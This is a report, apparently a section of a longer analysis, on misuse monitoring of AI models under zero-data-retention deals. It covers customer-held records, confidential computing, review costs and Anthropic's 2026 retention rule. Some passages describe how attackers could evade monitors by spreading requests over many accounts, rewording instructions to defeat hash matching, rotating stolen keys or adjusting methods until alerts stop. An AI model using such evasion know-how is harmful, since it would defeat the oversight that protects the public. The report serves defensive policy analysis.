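Anthropic claimed in its announcement that EFS gives customers "complete privacy", the same as ZDR, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. MindStudio, a software company, disputes this on its blog, arguing that Anthropic keeps a standing permission to read the data and that "zero data custody" would be a more accurate name. The DeepLearning.AI article similarly objects that, at both companies, software the company wrote still has to unlock and read the data, even if staff cannot see it.

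The companies say that only automated systems read the text. OpenAI adds that its staff have no copy of the customer's keys. Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", which suggests that the customer runs the tool. But the security chief at Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped shape EFS, said that the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection.

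The critics are right to object to the name, since EFS requires somebody to retain the text and ordinary ZDR doesn't. Their objection about access is less persuasive, because under ordinary ZDR the developer's software also reads every exchange in order to answer and screen it. EFS and Private Safety Processing add a copy that is kept long enough for software to read it again.

That copy creates new risks. A thief who breaks into the customer's storage can take weeks of conversations that would not have been stored under ZDR, and a court can demand them. In the *New York Times* copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, and OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. Someone suing the customer could presumably obtain logs on the customer's servers, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention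 Policies* notes that neither company had addressed whether someone suing the developer could do so.

A bank that already archives its staff's email may accept these risks because it has people and procedures for protecting such records. A small firm that chose ZDR so it would have no records to protect will find the risks harder to accept.

The customer also has to trust that the monitoring software does only what the developer claims. Key logs help a little, since they record when the software used the key, but they don't show whether it then sent a copy of the text elsewhere.

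### How hardware can prove which program is running

Confidential computing could provide better evidence. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and as it crosses a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it. Whoever controls the machine could then copy the data from its memory. A processor built for confidential computing seals off part of the memory, called a trusted execution environment, from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner.

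A distant customer still needs to know what is running inside it. A procedure called remote attestation answers that question, and usually works like this:

1. The processor loads the program into the sealed area and computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The program creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the sealed area.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hash and the public key. The chip maker's certificates let the customer check that a genuine chip signed it.
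4. The customer compares the hash with that of a version which it, or an auditor it trusts, has inspected. If they match, the customer encrypts its data with the public key and sends it.

0G (2026), which sells a service of this kind, uses Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Its system also signs every answer with the private key, so the customer can check that the answer came from the sealed area and that nobody changed it. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but it shows that the method can run large language models on current hardware.

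In customer-held monitoring, attestation would let the bank give its decryption key only to a version of the monitor that can output only a short alert. If the developer changed the monitor to copy whole conversations, the hash would change and the bank's system would withhold the key. Neither company promised such a check when it announced its system, although OpenAI is working on the technology. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, argued in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access, with guarantees that are easier to audit than a written policy.

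Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are especially hard for misuse detection because attackers keep changing their methods. When a new jailbreak appears, the developer wants a new monitor running the same day, but the new monitor has a different hash. If the bank takes a week to inspect it, attackers have a week to use the jailbreak. The bank could approve every update automatically, but it would then have to trust the developer again.

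A matching hash also proves only that a particular program is running, so somebody has to read the program and judge it. Developers have good reason not to publish their detection rules, because publishing them would help attackers as well as customers. An outside auditor could inspect the rules in confidence, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

Customers must also trust the companies that make the chips. The startup NEAR AI decrypts prompts only inside secure hardware, but its users still rely on NVIDIA's and Intel's designs to keep the data confidential as advertised (Jones, 2025, *Startups bet on encrypted AI to win over privacy-wary users*).

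### Private Inference

In November 2026, OpenAI began a small trial of Private Inference, which applies confidential computing to the model itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November that some customers had been invited. iXBT compares the service to the way Apple handles Siri requests in the cloud. OpenAI sells Private Inference and Private Safety Processing under the name Private Intelligence.

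Private Inference protects the text while the model generates its answer, which Private Safety Processing doesn't do. Under ZDR, OpenAI's servers hold the bank's prompt as readable text during that time, and the bank has to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nobody copies it. Sealed hardware would make copying much harder, even for someone with full control of the servers. OpenAI writes in a job advertisement for its private computing team that users' private data should stay private "even from OpenAI".

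The sealed area would also hide a criminal's prompts, so screening has to run inside it. Pattern monitoring has to run there too or receive the text under the customer's keys. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that users of such services must still trust the abuse monitoring systems, among other things, so they don't get the same guarantee as with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message.

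It is too early to know how well OpenAI has solved this. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the test customers, a launch date or a price. The project's leader, named only as Shekar, said OpenAI was acquiring more confidential computing capacity to expand, so hardware supply may be limiting the service.

### Misuse spread over several customers

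Better hardware can't help a monitor detect a pattern if it sees only part of that pattern. Moonshot, for example, spread its requests thinly over thousands of Claude accounts. If each account's prompts had been stored separately, a monitor that read one store at a time would have found almost nothing suspicious. Account records could still have connected the accounts, but they wouldn't have shown what the accounts were being used for.

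Each customer's monitor could send the developer something less revealing than text, such as a hash. Alibaba's system added the same instruction to every request, so if each monitor had sent Anthropic a hash of any recurring instruction, thousands of accounts would have produced the same hash. But an attacker can defeat exact matching by varying one word of the instruction from account to account. A looser comparison that still matches reworded text has to reveal more about what the text means, which customers want to keep private.

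Both companies want to catch misuse coordinated across accounts, but neither explained in its announcement whether its software can compare different customers' accounts. A single customer, such as a large bank, can have many accounts, so both companies could be describing software that only compares accounts within one customer.

Eligibility rules reduce the danger because a network of false accounts is unlikely to qualify for either system, and Anthropic can keep storing the text of customers who don't qualify. But attackers can also gain access through customers who do qualify. The life-science platform behind the chikungunya application kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention (ZDR), and the French-speaking activist worked entirely with stolen keys. If an attacker switches between keys stolen from five companies, each company's monitor receives only about a fifth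 of the evidence.

### When the customer is the problem

EFS works best when the customer is the victim. The bank wants to know about a stolen key, a dishonest employee or an agent that has broken into an internal database. It can also find out much more than Anthropic could, because it knows its own staff and can look at their computers.

The same arrangement helps a company whose managers are planning an attack. The Safety Case would go to those managers, who would learn that the monitor had detected something and could change their methods until the warnings stopped. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify what happens if a customer ignores a case. Private Safety Processing is stronger here because OpenAI also learns of the alert and can suspend the account, whatever the customer does.

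An offender who controls the storage could also delete the records or disable the key before the monitor reads them. To guard against this without keeping any text, a developer could store a hash of each exchange, have the monitor confirm that it had read a matching record, and refuse further requests if records were missing. The companies' announcements don't describe such a check.

Customers who neglect alerts are probably a more common problem than customers who misuse the model themselves. Help Net Security observes that customers now have to provide the staff to review alerts. A large bank has people on duty all night, but a 20-person software firm may not open a weekend Safety Case until Monday, long after a fast break-in is over.

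### Acting on an alert without seeing the evidence

OpenAI would find it hard to decide which accounts to suspend if its staff can't see why the software raised an alert. If 62% of alerts are correct, as in the earlier example of two-stage screening, suspending the accounts behind 100 alerts would stop 62 offenders and cut off 38 innocent customers. OpenAI could ask for an explanation first, but a hired security tester and an intruder would both say they had permission.

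OpenAI says customers can investigate alerts in their own records and choose to share relevant information if they appeal. The tester can send the contract and the conversations, but a law firm may not be able to do the same, because the text that would clear it may belong to a client who refuses to release it. A dishonest customer can share only the harmless half of a conversation, unless OpenAI can check that the record is complete. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given little detail on how it would handle false positives.

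Developers also learn less from a classifier's mistakes if they can't read the flagged text. When a classifier wrongly flags a toxicologist's question, the developer can normally add similar questions to the classifier's training examples. Under EFS, according to Pogorelec, customers' data isn't used to train models or classifiers. Anthropic can still write artificial examples or use traffic from customers who allow it. But the customers most likely to choose EFS are banks, hospitals and law firms, whose traffic is unusual, so errors specific to their work could last longer.

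If the thief in the example had used a new attack technique, the evidence would be in the bank's storage, and Anthropic could describe the technique to other developers only if the bank chose to share its findings.

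## What does monitoring cost, and who pays?

Storing prompts and answers is one of the cheapest parts of monitoring, though many business customers objected to Anthropic storing theirs. For a large developer, human review can cost thousands of times as much as storage, and losing customers over strict controls can cost even more. Customers who keep the records themselves take on a tiny storage bill and the job of reviewing alerts, which may cost them far more than the storage.

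### A budget for an imagined developer

Suppose a developer handles 1 billion exchanges a day, as in the earlier example, averaging 10,000 tokens each, for a total of 10 trillion tokens a day. Both numbers are assumptions, though long exchanges are common when agents resend files and earlier conversation with every request.

At 4 bytes per token, the developer adds 40 terabytes of text a day and holds 1,200 terabytes (1.2 million gigabytes) after 30 days. Toor, the marketing chief of the storage company Cloudian, lists Amazon's standard monthly prices as $0.023 per gigabyte for the first 50 terabytes, $0.022 for the next 450 and $0.021 after that. At those prices, storing 30 days of text would cost the developer $25,750 a month, or about $860 a day.

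Having a model reread the text costs much more. In late September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, and $10 for GPT-6 Astra, its strongest. A developer that runs its own models pays only for the computing, so these prices probably overstate its costs, but the table uses them because they are public.

| Item | Published inputs | Assumed inputs | Cost per day |
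|---|---|---|---|
| Storing all text for 30 days | Retention period, storage prices | 10 trillion tokens a day, 4 bytes each | $860 |
| Rereading all new text once with a cheap model | $0.10 per million tokens | Same traffic | $1,000,000 |
| Rereading 5.5% of it | Same price; 5.5% comes from Anthropic's trial | Same traffic | $55,000 |
| Checking 500,900 flagged exchanges with a strong model | $10 per million tokens read, $50 per million written | 10,000 tokens read and 1,000 written per flag | $75,000 |
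| Human review of 1,310 flags | None | Ten minutes per flag, $60 an hour | $13,100 |
| Human review of 500,900 flags | The 0.05% false alarm rate behind most of the flags | Same time and pay | $5,000,000 |
| Engineers who build and maintain the system | None | 50 people at $500,000 a year each | $68,000 |

The two flag counts come from the earlier example, before and after a second stage of screening. The table leaves out the cost of the first stage, which Anthropic estimates at about 1% of the cost of running a large model.

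Anthropic spent $8.95 billion (about $49 million a day) on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion (about $90 million a day) in revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If the imagined developer were the same size, rereading all its traffic once would add about 2% to its computing bill, and rereading 5.5% of it would add about 0.1%. These percentages depend heavily on the traffic estimate. At 100 trillion tokens a day, rereading everything would add about 20%, and a developer would have a strong reason to read selectively.

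Rereading has also become much cheaper. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% at the end of July, to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The same job would have cost $10 million a day before the cut, $2 million after it and $1 million with GPT-6 Luna in September. OpenAI's coding agent has an automatic reviewer that stops many risky actions, and its cost was expected to fall about tenfold, according to a post on OpenAI's forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*. But a cheap model may miss attacks that a stronger one would catch, as the Oxford benchmark showed for hidden instructions.

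The budget is for a monitor that reads each exchange once. Rereading the entire 30-day record every day would cost $30 million a day, a third of Anthropic's revenue.

On top of storage, AWS bills for requests, retrieval and data transfer. At the rates in flagbase.dev's *Amazon S3 Pricing*, saving 1 billion exchanges a day as separate files would cost $5,000 a day, nearly six times as much as storing them. Packing 1,000 exchanges into each file would reduce that to $5. Moving all the text out of Amazon's cloud would cost about $64,000 a month, two and a half times the storage bill, so it makes sense to run the monitor where the records are stored.

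### The people who read the flags

At ten minutes each, 1,310 flags take 218 hours to review, which is a day's work for 27 people. Flags arrive at weekends too, so the developer would need about 38 reviewers on five-day weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. Reviewing 500,900 flags would take more than 10,400 people working each day, which would require a total staff of about 14,600.

Ten minutes may be too short. The estimate assumes that the software shows the reviewer a summary or the suspicious passage. Reading a full exchange of 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words, would take half an hour at normal speed, and a complicated intrusion could take days to investigate.

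The $60 hourly pay is also an assumption. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many reviewers it has for API traffic or what they earn. OpenAI shares flagged content with outside companies that help review it. If reviewers earned $15 an hour instead of $60, reviewing 500,900 flags would still cost about $1.25 million a day, more than having the cheap model reread all the traffic. Experts who can judge a virology protocol would probably cost more than $60 an hour.

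Better filtering is therefore worth paying for. Checking a flag costs about 15 cents with the strong model in the budget, compared with $10 for a person. Spending $75,000 a day on the model would save almost $5 million in human review if the second stage performed as well as in the earlier example. If it repeated the first screen's mistake on 1% of the false flags, 6,310 flags would remain, enough work for about 131 people a day, which a developer of this size could still afford. However, the second stage misses 90 additional harmful exchanges.

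Better filtering can reduce the number of images that need review. In OpenAI's early internal tests, its new image classifier for child sexual abuse material cut that number by 48% while finding about as many abusive images as the existing system, Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. The images the new classifier flagged were therefore about twice as likely to contain abuse.

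A 48% cut would be very valuable to a team that already has a manageable number of images. In the text example, it would reduce 500,900 flags to about 260,000, which would still take more than 5,400 people a day to review. The number of flags would have to fall by a factor of hundreds before a small expert team could read the rest.

Developers can also set the number of reviews first, then review only the most suspicious exchanges. For cybercrime on a developer's main API, Redwood Research suggested that people might read the most suspicious 0.01%. With 1 billion exchanges a day, that is 100,000 reviews, which would take about 2,100 people and cost $1 million a day. Redwood suggested this when developers had much less traffic, and reviewing a fixed percentage costs more as traffic grows, even if the number of criminals stays the same.

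Banks have a similar problem. Their software flags unusual payments, and analysts clear the ones with an innocent explanation. However, a bank's compliance budget is a poor guide to what a developer should spend, because it also covers identity checks on customers, sanctions lists and reports to the authorities. A payment record is also much shorter than a long conversation with an agent. Banks have to monitor payments by law, which gives a careful bank some protection against being undercut by a rival that doesn't monitor. Anthropic imposed its retention rule without that protection. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company acknowledged the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow.

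### Refusals, delays and lost contracts

If the developer earns $90 million a day from 1 billion exchanges, it earns an average of 9 cents per exchange. The 500,000 mistaken refusals in the earlier example would then cost it about $45,000 a day in direct sales, which is a small loss unless the refusals drive customers away.

Agents are more likely to run into a mistaken refusal during a job because they send many requests to finish it. If an agent makes 200 requests and each has an independent 0.05% chance of being mistakenly refused, about 9.5% of jobs will have at least one mistaken refusal. But mistaken refusals cluster in certain fields, so most customers would notice fewer interruptions and a security team would notice many more. Such a team might move all its work to another developer because of problems with a small part of it.

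A developer can send blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. When Claude Fable 5 launched, its safeguards passed such requests to Opus 4.8, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. The customer still gets an answer, though it may be worse. Anthropic also damaged trust by initially obscuring when the safeguards were active, which upset AI researchers (Fortune, 2026). Telling customers about every switch would have avoided this, but it would also give attackers feedback on what triggers the safeguards.

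Checks also take time. If a half-second check delayed each of the agent's 200 requests, a job would take 100 seconds longer. If only 5.5% of requests needed the check, the average delay per job would be 5.5 seconds, so two-stage screening saves time as well as computing. Some customers pay heavily for speed. OpenAI sells a Fast mode that, based on its price list, appears to cost double the standard rate.

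Identity checks delay sales too. If a customer worth $1 million a year has to wait two weeks for approval, the developer misses about $38,000 in revenue, and the customer may try a competitor in the meantime. These checks now extend beyond cybersecurity. OpenAI requires approval for a version of Astra set up for legal work, and restricts one of its life-science models to approved internal research. OpenAI may recover some of the cost of these checks through higher prices. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which also requires approval, costs about three times as much per input token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI gives no reason for the difference, and the cyber model may be more expensive to run.

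Securing stored conversations will probably cost more than storing them. Besides limiting and logging access, Anthropic uses tools that prevent its reviewers from exporting data, according to JetStream Security, a security company. Engineers have to build and test those controls, and at the salary assumed in the budget, one engineer costs $500,000 a year, compared with about $309,000 for storing all the text.

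Engineering costs don't shrink much for smaller developers. With a hundredth of the traffic, rereading 5.5% of the text would cost $550 a day, but a team of 50 would still cost $68,000 a day. A small developer would have to hire fewer engineers and accept a weaker system, or buy a system from somebody else.

Lost contracts could be the largest cost. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express. Losing one of them would reduce revenue by more than the budget's storage costs for three years. The loss from the retention rule is hard to measure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, lists the rule as one of several reasons for slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI.

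Anthropic still earned $16.8 billion that quarter, 45% more than the quarter before, so the rule can't have driven most customers away. But if it cost the company even 1% of its revenue, the loss was about $168 million. By comparison, the imagined developer would spend about $92 million a quarter rereading all its text and $77,000 storing it. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue, because Anthropic would have spent money serving those customers. Even so, a developer that looks only at its computing bill will badly underestimate what strict monitoring costs. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customers' feedback on data retention and safeguards as well as price.

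### What customers pay when they hold the records

Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's cloud provider bills for storing, reading, writing and moving the records, and for managing encryption keys. Metz reports that EFS customers still have to keep 30 days of text, which Anthropic's announcement had left unclear.

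These charges are small. Suppose a bank sends and receives 1 billion tokens a day in 100,000 exchanges. Thirty days of text comes to 120 gigabytes, which costs $2.76 a month to store. Saving every exchange as a separate file would add about $15, and moving all the text out of the cloud would add about $11. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's strongest models, expects the storage fees to be "immaterial" next to what customers already pay for cloud storage.

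The bank may save money compared with letting Anthropic store the text. When the bank adds another company that holds sensitive data, it has to notify its own customers and update contracts, according to businesses Anthropic consulted. If an integrator has 500 business customers and spends two hours on each at $200 an hour, this work costs $200,000. Customers also pay for other controls over where their data goes. OpenAI charges eligible customers 10% more for recent models if they choose the region where it stores their data. A company that spends $1 million a year on tokens would pay up to $100,000 extra, far more than it would pay to store its own records under EFS.

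OpenAI divides the costs in a similar way. Customers who store the text for Private Safety Processing must set up the storage and meet further technical requirements. When OpenAI holds the encrypted records itself, it presumably pays for the storage. Customers with zero data retention are also responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules.

Reviewing alerts is the expensive part of monitoring. According to Abdullahi, under EFS the customer's security team reads what Anthropic's reviewers would otherwise read, and then has to report back to Anthropic. In the November beta, Anthropic also receives its own alert, without access to the text.

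A large bank already employs people who can do this monitoring. A company with no such staff would need to hire at least five to keep one on duty at all hours, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40. Assuming each costs $150,000 a year, the five would cost $750,000 a year.

Most companies would have little for such a team to do. If the 1,310 daily flags were spread evenly over the roughly 11,900 customers who each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, each customer would get one about every nine days. A central team at the developer would see all the flags and get much better at telling a real attack from a false alarm. A small firm would more likely rely on an on-call engineer or pay an outside security company, and either may take longer to recognise an attack than someone who reads these flags every day.

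## What happened when one developer required data retention?

In June 2026 Anthropic risked losing customers by requiring data retention. From 9 June, any company that wanted to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to agree to have its prompts and answers stored for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform, even to companies that had zero data retention (ZDR) for other models. Twelve weeks later Anthropic announced a system that would let customers hold the records themselves, and it let some of them use Fable with ZDR until the system was ready.

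### The June rule

The rule affected only companies with zero data retention (ZDR), which could keep the new models separate from the rest of their work. Anthropic told those using Microsoft Foundry to set up a separate Azure subscription for Fable. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic promised to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases and not to use it for training or any purpose unrelated to safety. Forrester still called the change a "huge adjustment" for enterprises.

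Anthropic had a lot to lose. A week earlier, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had put the company ahead of OpenAI, largely because of its early focus on business customers, and discussed its plans to go public. Anthropic did leave customers an alternative among its own models, saying it would not impose a similar requirement on the latest version of Opus, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

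### How customers reacted

Microsoft objected almost immediately. On 10 June Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. The Free Press Journal reports that the restriction covered only the models available to Microsoft staff in internal versions of GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant, and that staff could still choose other Claude models. Microsoft was meanwhile offering Fable 5 to its own customers on Foundry.

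Even a narrow restriction matters when the customer is large enough. Two companies bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, which would be about $3.3 billion for the first half of 2026. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) notes that many people believe the two companies are Microsoft and SpaceX.

Many regulated companies told Anthropic that only their own staff could review flagged conversations, because rules limit who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. CX Today reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That is too sweeping, since such companies already keep sensitive data with cloud companies under contract. Anthropic itself said many customers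 found retention "difficult".

Reports of wider restrictions followed in September. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relayed a story from the news site The Information on 14 September, and Global Security Mag described what three of the companies had done:

- Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, pressed Anthropic for irrevocable ZDR guarantees before it would offer the latest Claude model through its products.
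- Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own Nemotron models for proprietary projects.
- Booz Allen, a consulting firm and government contractor, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work that involved proprietary software.

By then Anthropic had announced its alternative, temporary ZDR, though some of these restrictions may be older than the announcement. The offer would not have satisfied Palantir anyway, because Palantir wanted a permanent guarantee for a product it sells. Anthropic can withdraw the temporary ZDR, and by default it covers only a customer's internal applications.

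These companies also feared that developers would train models on their intellectual property. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI faced similar questions, although it had kept ZDR. Both developers say they don't train on business customers' data by default, but both collect metadata about how customers use their products. Claudionor Coelho, an adviser to the security company Ridge Security, asked whether developers use such metadata to decide which industries to enter. He offered no evidence that they do, but a company has reason to worry if its supplier may become its competitor.

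Some security practitioners thought the objections were overblown. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that companies already keep logs of their databases and email, and had once raised the same objections to cloud storage. He said anyone with data too sensitive for a 30-day log could run an open-weight model on their own machines, as his firm does. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs expected all newer models to have the same requirement and customers to get used to it. His prediction was plausible only if other developers adopted the requirement too, because otherwise customers could buy a strong model elsewhere.

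Donald McFarlane, a board member at the security company Xcape, made a better argument for the customers: thousands of dull interactions can together reveal something extremely sensitive about a company. Pattern monitoring also depends on what interactions reveal when combined, so a record complete enough to show that seven innocent-looking questions add up to a break-in could also show that a company is preparing a takeover.

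### OpenAI declines to follow

In a mid-August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic warned that the rule could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". It also predicted that customers who expected ZDR would dislike the rule, but called it "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks. The prediction was out of date when the report appeared, since Microsoft's restriction had been in the news two months earlier. Anthropic probably drafted the passage around the time of the launch.

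The prediction about competitors remained open only until 19 August, the week after the report came out, when OpenAI said it would keep offering ZDR on its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, its system for monitoring records that customers control. OpenAI didn't dispute Anthropic's technical argument for pattern monitoring. But it was still testing the system with early customers, so it promised ZDR on its strongest models before the new monitoring was available to most ZDR customers.

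OpenAI was not necessarily the less cautious company overall. The day before, it had said it had paused some work on training new models because of safety concerns, while Anthropic said it saw no current need to do the same. But customers who disliked Anthropic's retention terms now had a clear alternative, which is why Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the rule "a big unforced error."

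### ZDR first, monitoring later

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. EFS wasn't ready, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime.

Anthropic still monitored these customers to some extent. It says that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems continue to apply to their traffic, and that the arrangement affects only the retention and review of stored data. But as under ordinary ZDR, Anthropic didn't keep the text of requests that the classifiers hadn't flagged, so it couldn't look for patterns in them.

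In the same announcement that offered that level of monitoring, Anthropic wrote that "it is not sufficient" to analyse each interaction separately and then discard it. By the company's own standard, eligible customers could use some of its strongest models without adequate monitoring until they moved to EFS. The public beta opened on 23 November, 83 days after the announcement. The original rule had applied without this exemption for 84 days.

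Anthropic limited the danger by choosing who was eligible, restricting the offer mainly to internal business applications, and reserving the right to withdraw it if it was misused. These conditions should keep out a front company set up by criminals. They do much less against someone who steals a key from an employee of an eligible bank, and Anthropic had just named stolen business credentials as a form of misuse that is hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

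The exemption now also applies beyond the models it was meant for. Anthropic added Fable 5.2 to its list of covered models on 9 November, and eligible customers can use it with ZDR too. The table shows the position in late November 2026 for a company using any version of Fable.

| Terms | Who stores the text | Pattern monitoring of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Automatic, and staff can review what it flags |
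| EFS beta, for eligible customers | The customer, for 30 days | Automatic, and the customer's staff review what it flags |
| Temporary ZDR, for eligible customers | Nobody, apart from any flagged text Anthropic keeps | None |

Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for these models, told Metz that under EFS the software makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If scans are several hours apart, a break-in that takes two or three hours could be over before the next scan. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested EFS privately before the beta, according to Abdullahi. EFS doesn't yet work on Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic says only that temporary ZDR is available "for a limited time".

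### Did the rule cost Anthropic sales?

The rule almost certainly delayed some sales. In the September announcement, the payments company Stripe said EFS would let it use the covered models, and another customer said the safeguards allowed it to apply AI in parts of its business where it previously couldn't. Anthropic chose these statements to promote EFS, but they imply that the June rule had kept customers from using Anthropic's best models for some work.

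It is unclear how much business Anthropic lost. Constellation Research reports that shortly before the reversal, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue". He also correctly predicted that the replacement would technically resemble zero data retention (ZDR). But Levie said he was guessing, and he had no access to Anthropic's accounts.

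Anthropic's revenue growth slowed after the rule took effect. Its revenue totals imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Quarterly growth therefore fell from about 146% to 45%, and the increase in dollars fell from $6.9 billion to $5.2 billion. The rule covered only the last three weeks of the second quarter but most of the third, so the timing is consistent with the rule having slowed growth.

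The timing fits several other explanations too:

- **Price.** Axios reported a week before the rule that some companies were having second thoughts about their AI spending and looking at cheaper models. Anthropic then cut the estimated cost of typical work on Fable by 25% in September, so a customer whose use stayed the same paid less.
- **Quality and competition.** Besides the rule, Mowshowitz blames unpopular models and OpenAI's progress.
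- **The season.** He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter.

Anthropic has not published sales or usage figures for Fable 5 alone, and even a large effect of the retention requirement on that model might not show in the company's overall revenue. Microsoft employees who couldn't choose Fable could still choose another Claude model, so Anthropic might have replaced a lost Fable sale with an Opus one. It would have lost the sale entirely if a company had switched to OpenAI.

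The most reassuring figure, Anthropic's net revenue retention rate, is of little use for judging whether the rule reduced revenue. The Indian Express reports a rate of about 900%, which means that a group of customers who spent $100 one year spent about $900 the next, even counting those who left. Customers can't have been leaving in large numbers. But if the same group would have spent $1,000 without the rule, Anthropic would have lost a tenth of its potential revenue from them, and the rate would still be about 900%.

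### The case that competition weakened a safeguard

Anthropic said that storing the text was essential and that the rule would put its business at most risk if competitors didn't adopt it too. OpenAI didn't, and 13 days later Anthropic gave ZDR back to some of the customers who had lost it. The order of events is the best evidence that Anthropic didn't base its timetable on safety alone. It could have kept the June rule until EFS was ready, and reluctant companies could have used other Claude models for another 12 weeks. Instead, it exempted some customers before EFS was ready and later extended the exemption to a newer model.

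Anthropic's legal form gave it some room to keep the retention rule under commercial pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, which according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. Anthropic was also already expected to sell shares when it imposed the rule, so it was willing to accept some commercial risk for safety. On this view, it was willing to do so only until a rival offered customers better terms.

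Even when EFS works as planned, it also gives up review by Anthropic's own investigators, who see attacks on many companies.

### The case that customers got a better safeguard built

Neither company ran pattern monitoring on the text of ordinary ZDR customers before June, but both had begun to introduce it by November. Anthropic's rule made ZDR customers choose between their privacy terms and its best models, which gave those customers a reason to help design a system that offered both. Competition then pushed the two developers to find monitoring that these customers would accept.

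The design work also probably began before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks, which it could hardly have done in 13 days. Metz notes that Bloomberg reported in August that Anthropic was developing such a system. OpenAI's announcement may have hurried Anthropic's announcement and the temporary ZDR, but the objections of Anthropic's own customers better explain EFS itself.

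A strict rule also lets a developer monitor only the companies that accept it. If a bank responded by moving to a rival's equally capable model under ZDR, neither developer could look for patterns in its requests, and the June rule would have made detection worse. If the bank stayed on an older Claude model instead, someone who stole its API key at least couldn't use Fable, but older models are still dangerous. Anthropic's September threat report describes cyberattacks that ran from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, none of which was subject to the June rule.

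### Which facts would decide between them

The temporary ZDR exemption weakened the safeguard by Anthropic's own standard. How serious this was depends on how much Fable traffic the exemption covered, which Anthropic hasn't published. If only a few dozen banks were testing internal tools for three months, it would be a small concession for a system they will use for years. The case that competition weakened the safeguard would be much stronger if the exemption covered a large share of business use. A lack of known attacks from those months would prove little, because Anthropic has no stored text to search for attacks that screening missed.

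Comparing EFS with the June rule would require running the same simulated attacks against both. Suppose 100 companies with ZDR want a model as strong as Fable and each suffers one attack. Under the June rule, 40 accept storage, and Anthropic detects 80% of the attacks on them, or 32 attacks. The other 60 move to a rival with ZDR, where nobody detects a pattern. If all 100 accept EFS, it has to detect more than 32% of attacks to do better. If 90 had accepted the June rule, EFS would have to detect more than 72%. The comparison therefore depends as much on how many companies refused Anthropic's terms, and where they went, as on the quality of the monitoring.

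Anthropic's internal records could show whether it had planned to offer ZDR before EFS was ready, or decided to do so only after OpenAI's announcement. Outsiders can see whether the temporary ZDR ends. If AWS ends it on Bedrock on 31 December, as planned, and Anthropic moves its own customers to EFS soon afterwards, the exemption will have been transitional, as both companies describe it. If the companies instead keep extending the exemption to new models, customers will in effect have won back the old terms.

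## When does it pay a developer to monitor strictly?

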